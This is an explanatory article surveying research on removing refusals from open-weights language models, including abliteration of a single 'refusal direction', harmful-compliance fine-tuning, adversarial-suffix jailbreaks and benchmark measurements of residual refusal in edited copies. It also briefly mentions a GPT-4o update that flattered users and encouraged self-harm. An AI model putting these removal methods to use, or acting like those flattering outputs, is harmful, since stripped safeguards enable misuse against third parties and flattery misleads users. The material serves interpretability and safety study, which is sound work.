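# Refusal removal in open-weights language models, and what refusal training still accomplishes

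## The dispute over refusals in open-weights models

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Most developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish open-weights models, which anyone can download, run and change. Anyone who has the weights can change them so that the model stops refusing, and people often do this and share the results. Developers still train the models they publish to refuse, and people disagree about what those refusals still accomplish.

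### How a model comes to refuse

The network behind a language model consists of layers of simple processing units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, training adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model learns most of what it knows. In post-training, they refine the model with much smaller sets of examples, and with rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones. Refusal training, which teaches a model which requests to refuse, is part of post-training.

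OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an example. The larger of these two open-weights models has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train on trillions of tokens (fragments of words). In post-training, OpenAI then taught both models to reason step by step, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse on a wide range of content, including illicit advice. The larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

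Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. A developer can fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, or on a language that the original company neglected, and this adaptability is a large part of why people want open weights. The same technique can train a model to comply with harmful requests, using examples in which it complies. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that customers can tailor the model to their applications and that malicious parties can enhance its harmful capabilities.

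### Downloaded copies and hosted ones

In ChatGPT, OpenAI has wrapped several models in a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system may include an external filter, a separate program that blocks harmful requests or answers and is not part of the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company running its own model can also check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce its terms of use (by closing accounts, for instance) and withdraw a model that turns out badly. In 2025, OpenAI reverted an April update of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people run their own copies of the weights, which were being downloaded more than 3 million times a month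 when Casper and colleagues wrote.

A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls trivial. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Much of the argument about open weights is therefore about refusals, which are one safeguard among several on a hosted service but may be the only one when people run a copy on their own machines.

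Safeguards can differ between copies of the same open-weights model. A firm that runs the model for its own customers can add filters and monitoring, and OpenAI tells such firms that they will need to in some contexts. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports on joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights. Safeguards can still be enforced in some deployments, since a careful firm's filters apply to its customers whatever a hobbyist does with the same model at home.

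### Getting round a refusal and removing it

A user can sometimes get around a model's refusal by wording the request cleverly, which is called jailbreaking. Jailbreaking doesn't change the weights, so the model still refuses the next person who asks plainly, and the jailbreaker may need a new wording next time. On a hosted service, the company may also notice the attempts and adjust the model or close the account.

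Refusal removal changes a model's weights. Once it has worked, users don't need clever wording to get answers the model would have refused, and anyone can copy the resulting file. The two methods are fine-tuning and abliteration, which edits the weights directly without ordinary fine-tuning. Abliteration draws on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. An edited model is a copy whose refusals someone has removed or weakened by either method.

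Casper and colleagues point out that clever prompts threaten open and closed models alike, and that open models also face tampering with their weights. Some companies do let customers fine-tune their closed models, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that removed a closed model's protections this way. But the company still runs the altered model and can shut it down. The dispute described here is about the removal of refusals, and the sceptics' claim is specific to open-weights models. If refusals were pointless merely because prompts can defeat them, they would be pointless on hosted services too.

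### The sceptical argument

In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion of the paper by Arditi and colleagues, one user wrote that removing "censorship" from open-weights models was now a "solved" problem, and that somebody will have published an edited copy within a few days of any release. The user tentatively concluded that the only reason left for developers to censor a model is "to avoid lawsuits, not reduce improper usage". This is one person's opinion, offered without measurements, but specialists have said similar things. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the computer scientist Justin Cappos, who called safeguards on open weights "effectively meaningless".

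Written out in steps, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Anyone can edit the weights of a released model.
2. Editing removes the refusals cheaply and without loss.
3. Edited copies reach anyone who wants one.
4. So refusals in a released model do not reduce misuse.
5. So they serve only as legal cover for the developer.

Premise 1 is true of permission and access, but much less true of skill. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users, who do not modify weights; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. They add that serving and fine-tuning the very largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The sceptic can concede all of this, because the argument requires only one competent person to edit the model and share the file. Tse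 and colleagues describe this happening when a capable team strips the safeguards and ordinary users download the result. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3.

Premise 2 makes several claims. The claim about price appears to have the most support: *MAIAM* cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing. "Without loss" is more contentious, and other people in the Hacker News thread objected to it. One replied that every edited model they had tried was less capable than the original and still refused many requests or answered them with garbage. Others blamed older techniques and said that recent ones did much better. Another reported that the established methods had stopped working on some of the latest models, at least for a time. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal, but it shows that "removed" can mean different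 things. An edited model may have lost some ability, and it may also keep residual refusal, meaning that it still refuses a share of harmful test requests.

On premise 3, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a 2025 opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counts thousands of publicly available edited versions of advanced open-weights models, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss alone. Nobody in the dispute seriously denies that such copies are easy to find, but people draw very different conclusions from this. Özcan and colleagues want safeguards that are harder to remove and shared standards for deciding what to release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weights models and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He opposes a ban and calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently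 capable models, open and closed. The Hacker News commenter concluded that the refusals themselves have no protective use.

The step from the premises to line 4 depends on the unstated assumption that people who would misuse a model actually get an edited copy. Premise 3 covers only people who want one. If someone makes a harmful request to the ordinary version, gets a refusal and drops the idea, the refusal has prevented a misuse, even if edited copies were easy to find. People may also want an edited copy without intending harm, and several people in the Hacker News thread were complaining about refusals of questions they thought innocent. The number of edited copies in circulation is therefore weak evidence about misuse for either side.

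The step to line 5 has a gap too. Even if refusals did nothing against misuse, they could have some function other than legal cover. The commenter also gave no argument for the claim in line 5 that refusals protect a developer in court.

### Three replies

People who think that refusals still matter give three different reasons, and it is possible to accept one while rejecting the others.

The reply about ordinary users is that many people lack either the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* likewise ties the reversal of safeguards to actors with the technical skill to fine-tune. Lack of skill counts against premise 1 taken literally, but does little against premise 3, because downloading a copy that someone else has edited takes far less skill than editing one.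 The point about incentive is harder for the sceptic to answer. Someone who makes it can grant all three premises and still deny that line 4 follows, because plenty of people will not look for an edited copy even when it is free. Settling the dispute would require knowing how many of those who meet a refusal and would have done harm find another route, and how many stop.

Defenders who cite legal exposure agree with the sceptic about what refusals do. They deny none of the premises, and their reply is compatible with line 4. They object to the word "only" in line 5, or more precisely to the dismissal it implies. If a developer would face greater legal risk by publishing a model with no refusals than by training them in, then limiting that risk is a real function of refusal training and a sensible reason to do it. Whether the law works this way is uncertain, and developers' candour complicates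 the question. OpenAI states in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals, so it could hardly say later that it had not foreseen the possibility. Even so, the sceptic and the defender both assume that refusals help the developer.

The reply about default behaviour is that line 5 does not follow from line 4. Default behaviour is what a released model does for users who have not edited it, and OpenAI describes the gpt-oss models as trained to follow its safety policies "by default". A business may build a product on such a model, and the product's customers will never see the weights. Refusal training also affects some uses of the product that are not misuse in the sceptic's sense. A person in distress who asks a chatbot about methods of self-harm has no plan to acquire an edited model, and how the unedited one responds may matter a good deal. So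 a defender can concede that every determined wrongdoer already has an edited copy and still hold that refusal training affects how the model responds to everyone else.

This last reply depends on the refusals surviving ordinary modifications to the model, and they may not. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used data can unintentionally erode a model's safety training. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance that Help Net Security describes, merging or compressing a model can also weaken its built-in protections while leaving its task performance intact. A business that has only adapted a model to its own documents may therefore be running one that refuses less than the version it downloaded, and may have no reason to suspect it.

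## What a refusal is inside a model

A model can lose its refusals and keep its other abilities because it learns the two at different stages of training. It learns about chemistry, programming and how confidence tricks work during pretraining. Refusal training comes later and can work by changing how the model responds to a certain kind of request, without erasing that knowledge. The evidence suggests that this is mostly what happens.

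*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 post in which Arditi and colleagues previewed their paper, summarises research suggesting that fine-tuning makes fairly small changes to a model's weights. Fine-tuning seems to adjust groups of units that already work together rather than build new ones. Similarly, Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, describes a study in which training against toxic language left a model's capacity for toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. Arditi and colleagues note that rescaling a small number of weights was enough to undo this training.

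It is less clear how much of a refusal comes from fine-tuning. The preview post treats refusal as developing only at that stage, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that base models, which have had only pretraining, already refuse a substantial share of requests. On that view, refusal training strengthens a tendency the model picked up from ordinary text. Joad and colleagues add that the mechanism is much weaker in base models. On either account, the model acquires its knowledge before refusal training, which leaves most of that knowledge intact.

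### A toy model of a direction

As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. This list is the internal activity that researchers study. Suppose it had only two numbers. The first records how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, and the second records the topic, with 3 for chemistry and 8 for cooking. A request for a poison might produce (9, 3), and a question about why iron rusts might produce (1, 3).

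If someone forces the first number to 0, the poison request becomes (0, 3). The topic is still chemistry, and the model can use everything it learned about the subject, but nothing triggers a refusal. If someone instead forces the first number to 9, a request for a soup recipe becomes (9, 8), and the model refuses it.

In a real model the list has thousands of entries, and refusal strength is a weighted sum of many of them, so no single entry stands for refusal. Suppose that in the toy example refusal is the sum of the two numbers and topic is their difference. Then (6, 4) means a refusal strength of 10 and a topic of 2. Changing the list to (1, −1) brings refusal to 0 and leaves the topic at 2. Both entries fall by 5, which moves the list along a line where the sum changes and the difference stays fixed. Researchers call such a line a direction.

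They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when the two are at right angles, as the sum and the difference are in the toy example. When two directions are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the position along the other.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they compared internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and selected a single direction that separated the two. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and suppressing the direction removed most of those refusals. Strengthening the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that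 the information could be dangerous.

The preview post explains this as a bottleneck. Requests about fraud, weapons and harassment have little in common as text, but they may all produce the same intermediate signal inside the model, which then triggers a refusal. If so, changing that signal affects refusals on every subject.

Editing the weights barely changed the models' general abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, before the edit and 79.8 afterwards. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse.

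The same direction also helped to explain one kind of jailbreak, in which a user adds a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request and the model complies. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string sharply weakened the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. This was one string in one small model, but it suggests that a jailbreak and an edit can act on the same signal.

Even in the original study, suppressing one direction did not always remove refusal. After the edit, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests when it received them alone, but with only 22.6% when they came with the developer's standing safety instructions. Qwen models showed little difference. The content of the instructions did not fully explain the gap.

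Arditi and colleagues presented their finding as proof that such a direction exists in these models, and said that it might not hold for larger or later ones. They also left open what the direction represents. It made the models refuse, but it could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal itself.

### Harmfulness without refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly good answer to this last question. The researchers recorded the internal activity of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the end of the user's request and again just before the answer began. The informative cases were the mistakes, in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, activity in these cases mostly resembled activity on other requests of the same harmfulness. Just before the answer, it resembled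 activity on other requests that got the same response.

Researchers extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. To tell them apart, they asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Because "Certainly" signals harm in this test, a model that is merely inclined to refuse will still tend to say "No". Pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

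The opposite answers in the harm test are better evidence than the geometry that the two directions have different functions. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, but a low value is weak evidence by itself. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) points out, for a model whose activity is a list of 3,584 numbers, that two directions chosen without reference to each other are nearly at right angles by default. Zhao and colleagues do offer a higher value for comparison, a similarity of 0.57 between activity on refused requests and the refusal direction.

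*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar division in one multilingual model. The signal that separated harmful from harmless requests was weak and peaked in the middle layers. The change that accompanied a refusal grew much larger in the late layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm signal throughout. This could explain why a model that detects harm in several languages can still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

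Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with other harmful requests too, but their internal signals for harm and refusal changed little. This suggests that the training mainly altered how the models responded to those signals. A model that has lost its refusals may therefore still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

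Zhao and colleagues propose using the harm signal as a built-in detector, which outperformed a separate filter model on some kinds of jailbreak. In Qwen2, it detected 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasive wording, compared with 17.8% for the filter, but it did worse than the filter on another kind of disguise. The detector could be useful on a hosted service, but the user of a downloaded copy could leave it out, like any external filter.

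### Several directions, or one

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues questioned whether refusal has only one direction. They searched for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models by optimisation rather than by comparing average activity. They found cone-shaped regions with up to five dimensions in which the directions they sampled could control refusal, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly in the larger cones. Within the Qwen family, bigger models supported cones of more dimensions, perhaps because their lists of numbers are longer (5,120 entries in the 14-billion-weight model, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-weight model).

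Many directions could still reflect a single mechanism, even if they are at right angles to each other. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that suppressing one of two perpendicular directions early in the network also weakened the other in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if suppressing either left the expression of the other unchanged in every layer examined. Several directions approximately met this stricter standard and still controlled refusal, although each additional one was less effective. The researchers had trained all of them towards the same sample answers, and acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

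*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) studied how safety training changes a model's internal activity. One dominant direction in those changes predicted whether the model would refuse, and several directions at right angles to it also predicted refusal. This is weaker evidence than showing that altering a direction changes whether the model refuses, because a direction can accompany a refusal without helping to cause it.

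Joad and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. They sorted refusals into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, requests too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They then derived a direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma. Yet pushing a model along almost any of them had the same effect of making it refuse more and more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything.

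The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. Some produced moral judgements, others terse confusion, and others statements that a computer program has no body or feelings. Joad and colleagues then broke the activity into smaller features and found a core that many categories shared, along with a long tail of features specific to one style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports something similar for two common reasons to refuse. One direction made models cite the limits of their knowledge and another made them cite safety, although the size of the effects varied considerably between model families.

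Suppressing refusal directions had less uniform effects than strengthening them. When Joad and colleagues suppressed a direction derived from safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A single direction that reflected all 11 categories together reversed between about 70% and 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Most directions derived from a single category reversed far fewer on the same mixed set. The shared core therefore accounts for most refusals, but not all of them.

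The most recent of these studies, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), defines the dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably control it. Control should improve as researchers add directions up to that number, then level off. In Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, one direction was again enough to control safety refusals. Different ways of deriving the direction often worked about equally well, which fits the finding of Wollschläger's group that there are many usable directions.

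Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety training by instructing the models to refuse everything, including a question about the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Even with five directions, they could not reliably control these refusals. Suppression had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. The direction behind safety refusals did little to suppress the instructed ones. The experiment used only two small models and 50 test requests in each setting, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that part of the disagreement comes from calling different behaviours "refusal".

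### The first words of an answer

Safety training can also be narrow in how much of the answer it affects. A model generates one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can compare these probabilities at each position between a safety-trained model and its counterpart without safety training. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens *w* of P(*w*) × log[P(*w*)/Q(*w*)], where P and Q are the two models' probabilities. It is zero where the models assign the same probabilities.

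Suppose there are only two possible openings, and the trained model begins with "Sorry" 90% of the time while the untrained one does so 10% of the time. The divergence at the first token is then about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If both models continue the same way after a given opening, the divergence at every later token is zero.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found roughly this pattern in real models and called it shallow safety alignment. Models with safety training differed from those without it mostly in the first few tokens of a response. Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a simple refusal phrase made it about as safe as a safety-trained one on the researchers' tests. But little protection remains once an answer has started in some other way. According to the paper, this shallowness makes models vulnerable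 to fine-tuning and some jailbreaks.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense. It reports a training design that spreads the difference over an assessment the model makes before committing to an answer.

The shallowness appears to affect the model's behaviour more than its detection of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signals about the safety of an answer persist while the model is writing it. These signals are strong when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and much weaker in the words the model generates. A model halfway through a harmful answer may therefore carry a usable signal of harm and still keep writing, which is consistent with the separation that Zhao and colleagues found. The single direction may also work this way in practice, since a signal present just before the answer could determine the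 opening words, and the rest of the refusal would follow from them.

### What the geometry implies for removal

If one signal controls refusal on every subject and knowledge is stored elsewhere in the model, removing refusals should be cheap and should barely reduce the model's ability. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion weights at under $5. Unlike fine-tuning, their edit required no examples of harmful answers.

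A more complicated representation of refusal would not necessarily protect a model. Fine-tuning removed refusals before anyone had published the refusal direction, and it doesn't require analyzing the model's internal activity. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* likewise describes a method that controls refusal in a 7-billion-parameter model without estimating the refusal direction. The method ends up far from that direction, which shows that there are other ways to control refusal, but not that the single direction is insufficient.

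Having several directions can make removal easier, because an editor has more options if suppressing any one of them is enough. Extra directions would protect a model only if they acted as backups, so that refusals persisted until an editor had suppressed all of them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B worked better than suppressing one, which is some evidence of backups. But the same experiment shows that an editor can suppress several at once.

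How much refusal overlaps with useful abilities probably matters more than how many directions it has. When Wang and colleagues tried to suppress instructed refusals in Qwen, the answers degraded badly, possibly because the directions also supported other abilities. If a safety refusal overlapped with other abilities in this way, removing it would also make the model worse at other tasks. In the models studied so far, safety refusals mostly do not seem to have this overlap.

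However, the models in the studies by Wollschläger, Zhao, Joad, Wang and their colleagues had 14 billion weights or fewer, far fewer than the larger gpt-oss model. Only the original 13 included bigger ones, several with around 70 billion weights. A newer model might also resist an edit for reasons unrelated to how it represents refusal. Young mentions self-repair, in which later layers compensate for what an edit removed. When he compared older and newer releases, he found that removal had become harder for some models but not for others.

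## Whether removal is a solved problem

Someone who calls refusal removal a solved problem could mean any of four things:

- Some edited copy of most open-weights models refuses very little.
- Removal works on every new release.
- Refusals disappear for every kind of request.
- Removal takes little time, money and skill.

The sceptical argument requires mainly that a good edited copy of each capable model be available for other people to download. But how much the original refusals can accomplish also depends on how soon that copy appears, what it still refuses and who can make one.

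### Ten models before and after editing

The most detailed measurements come from Young's November 2026 study, which used five pairs of models. Each pair had an older and a newer model from the same family, released 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four of the pairs had 22 to 32 billion weights, and the fifth pair was two small Qwen models.

Young applied four kinds of abliteration to the larger models and five to the small ones. Most kinds suppress one or more refusal directions, but one changes the weights without estimating a direction. For each kind, an automated search tried 100 versions. A fixed rule then picked the version that refused the fewest of 100 practice requests, considering only versions whose predictions for the first token of harmless answers stayed close to the original model's.

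The chosen versions then responded to 972 harmful requests. Of these, 772 came from four public test sets, and the other 200 were requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. WildGuard, a language model, classified each response as a refusal or not. The table shows the unedited models' refusal rates, followed by the lowest and highest rates across the four kinds of edit.

| Newer release | Before editing | After editing | Its predecessor, before | Its predecessor, after |
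|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0–74.3% | 76.8% | 3.9–47.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 0.6–90.1% | 88.3% | 26.6–73.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8–68.3% | 83.2% | 3.6–33.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0–28.5% | 55.7% | 3.7–32.8% |

One edit to Gemma-4-31B made it refuse slightly more often, and another almost eliminated its refusals. Testing only one of them would have given a very misleading impression of how well the model resists removal.

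The lower end of each range matters most to the sceptic, and it can go lower than Young's own edits took it. He also tested eight edited copies other people had published, covering five of his ten models. Four of these copies refused less than his best copy of the same model. A public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for his best, and a public copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. If we count the public copies too, each of the four newer models in the table has at least one edited copy that refuses 4% or less.

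A test with different requests gave similar results. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley (2026) reports on a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation he directs, that tested whether 27 models would help with terrorist activity. The two edited models in the sample, which anyone could download, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models is a small sample, but Hadley and Young both tested copies that were easy to find.

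Young looked for public edited versions of the ten original models he studied and found them for nine, although he measured the refusals of only some. It therefore seems close to true that every mid-sized model has an edited copy that refuses little. That describes the best available copy, and one downloaded at random may refuse considerably more.

### Whether newer releases resist removal

The creator of a widely used removal tool has claimed that standard edits work easily on older models but increasingly fail on the latest ones. If he is right, model developers may be getting better at making refusals last. Young tested the claim by comparing older and newer models in pairs. He counted removal as harder on the newer model if it kept more refusals after the same search, and he expected this in every pair and for every kind of edit. None of the four larger pairs met that standard.

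The OLMo pair fits the claim best. The two original models refused almost equally often, but one class of edit left an average of 36.9 percentage points more refusal on the newer model. The other class left about the same amount on both. The Mistral Small pair counts against the claim, because the edits brought both models down to similar levels even though the newer original had refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor. Even a single class of edit showed no consistent trend across families, leaving 26 points less refusal on the newer Gemma model than on the older one, but 34 points more on the newer Qwen model.

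Some of these differences may be due to chance. The automated search begins with random choices, so two searches on the same model can end with different edits. When Young repeated the searches on the small pair, residual refusal changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. One apparent difference of 14.2 points between the generations disappeared. He ran each search on the larger models only once. He allowed for this variation in two ways, and the OLMo increase was the only difference between generations that was distinguishable from chance under both.

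Outside the study, the makers of the tool reported that their edited copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused none of the 100 practice requests. Young ran the same kind of edit twice with the same default settings, and his versions refused 59 and 63. He did not establish why the results differed. People presumably publish their successes more often than their failures, so a published copy may reflect a lucky run, but people who download it don't need to repeat the edit.

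The fixed search budget also matters, because "harder" in Young's study means that more refusal remained after 100 attempts within a limit on how much the model could change. Some of the public copies differed more from their originals than his did, which may be why they refused less. He treats his figures as an upper bound on the refusal that a determined editor would leave.

The study also cannot show that safety training caused the resistance it found, because the models in each pair also differ in size, architecture and training data. Gemma and OLMo models, for example, rescale the output of each layer in a way that leaves part of a suppressed direction in place. Accounting for this rescaling in one kind of edit did not remove the OLMo difference, but the rescaling shows that a model's design can unintentionally make it resist an edit.

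The evidence doesn't show a general trend in either direction. An edit that works on last year's model may fail on this year's, as Young found at least once. But one failed edit is poor evidence that a model will keep its refusals, because a different edit or a second attempt at the same one may succeed.

### What counts as a refusal

All these figures depend on deciding whether each answer is a refusal, which can be done in several ways. The method that takes the least compute is to search the answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A program can do this instantly, so removal tools use it to guide their searches. It misses refusals in unusual wording, and it wrongly counts an answer as a refusal if the answer helps with the request but includes a stock phrase as a disclaimer.

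The alternative is to have a person or another language model read the whole answer. Joad and colleagues compared both approaches with human labels on dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them. WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. Most disputed cases were partial answers.

Two raters will sometimes agree by chance, so raw agreement can overstate how reliable a measure is. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each label half the answers as refusals. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so if they agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

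Joad and colleagues found a kappa of 0.93 between WildGuard and human labels, but Young cites another study that found only 0.61. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on the answers of edited models, which may be harder to classify.

Young's results suggest that phrase matching is less reliable on edited models. Its agreement with WildGuard (kappa) was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. He had predicted that phrase matching would undercount refusals, because he thought an edited model might learn to avoid the phrases without helping. In one informal comparison he cites, phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model found more than 33.

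But his own data did not generally show this pattern. When phrase matching was applied to only the first 100 tokens of an answer, as in the removal tool, it agreed with WildGuard on average across 42 edited models. On individual models, the two measures still differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. When applied to the full answer, phrase matching counted more refusals than WildGuard, 39.9% against 31.5%. The gap was about twice as wide for the public copies, which refused 22.9% of requests according to phrase matching and 6.4% according to WildGuard. Young attributes the excess to disclaimers that appear late in long answers.

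Without human labels, he could not say which measure was right. He checked WildGuard against a second language model, and the two agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.82. The OLMo increase was 32.3 points by the second model's labels, instead of 36.9. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because two automatic judges may make the same mistakes.

#### Partial answers

Many answers neither refuse outright nor give the user what they asked for, and researchers count them differently. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) does not count an answer as a refusal if it declines the core request but offers general guidance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on the topic of a harmful request but leaves out the usable specifics. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*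 (2026), which measures refusals of harmless requests, counts a partial refusal as half a refusal.

Suppose a model fully answers 50 of 100 requests, flatly refuses 30, and declines the other 20 but offers some general information. Its refusal rate is 30% if only flat refusals count, 50% if the other 20 also count as refusals, and 40% if each of those 20 counts as half a refusal.

The effect is about as large with real answers. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested unedited models on biology requests and sorted the answers into five classes. Strict refusals made up 30.2%. Counting empty or irrelevant answers as refusals raised the figure to 31.5%, and also counting partial compliance raised it to 47.3%.

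In Hadley's benchmark, 15% of all answers warned about the danger of the request and then supplied the content anyway. A search for stock phrases could easily count these as refusals, but the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* count them as compliance. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested open-weights models on translating and summarising sensitive documents for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, and found that a model that never refused could still attach disclaimers to over a quarter of its outputs. It also found that refusal was partly random, so the same request could get a different response the next time. Young, however, collected only one answer to each request.

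An edited model that rarely refuses therefore does not necessarily give harmful help in all its other answers. A second classifier in Young's study classified 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. By its classification, the rest did not do what the request asked. Gibberish made up no more than 0.6% of any model's answers, but the study's length limit cut off around two thirds of the non-refusals.

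The quality of an answer's content is even harder to judge automatically. In *Fool's Gold* (2026), an expert who did not know the automatic judge's verdicts reviewed 140 technical answers. The expert could not reach a decision on 39 and agreed with the judge on 72% of the rest. The effect of removal on a model's ability is a separate question from whether the model refuses.

### Different kinds of request

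A single refusal rate is an average over many subjects, and models refuse some subjects more than others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that unedited models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. A test with a larger share of questions about violent crime would therefore show a higher refusal rate for the same model. Refusal also depends on the stated purpose of a request. In Hadley's benchmark, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same technical content.

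Editing can reduce refusals more on some subjects than on others. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) applied one fixed kind of edit to 24 open-weights models. The researchers work for a security company that wants a model to help with authorised hacking, and they hoped to remove only refusals about cybersecurity. On average across the models, refusals about cybercrime fell by 15.5 percentage points, but refusals about misinformation, which the edit did not target, fell by 22.3 points. Refusals about copyright fell by only 8.2 points on average, and in some models they rose.

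The edit was most selective on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. On the researchers' own test set, its refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. It still refused every request for explicit content, 88% of requests for misinformation and 75% of requests about violence.

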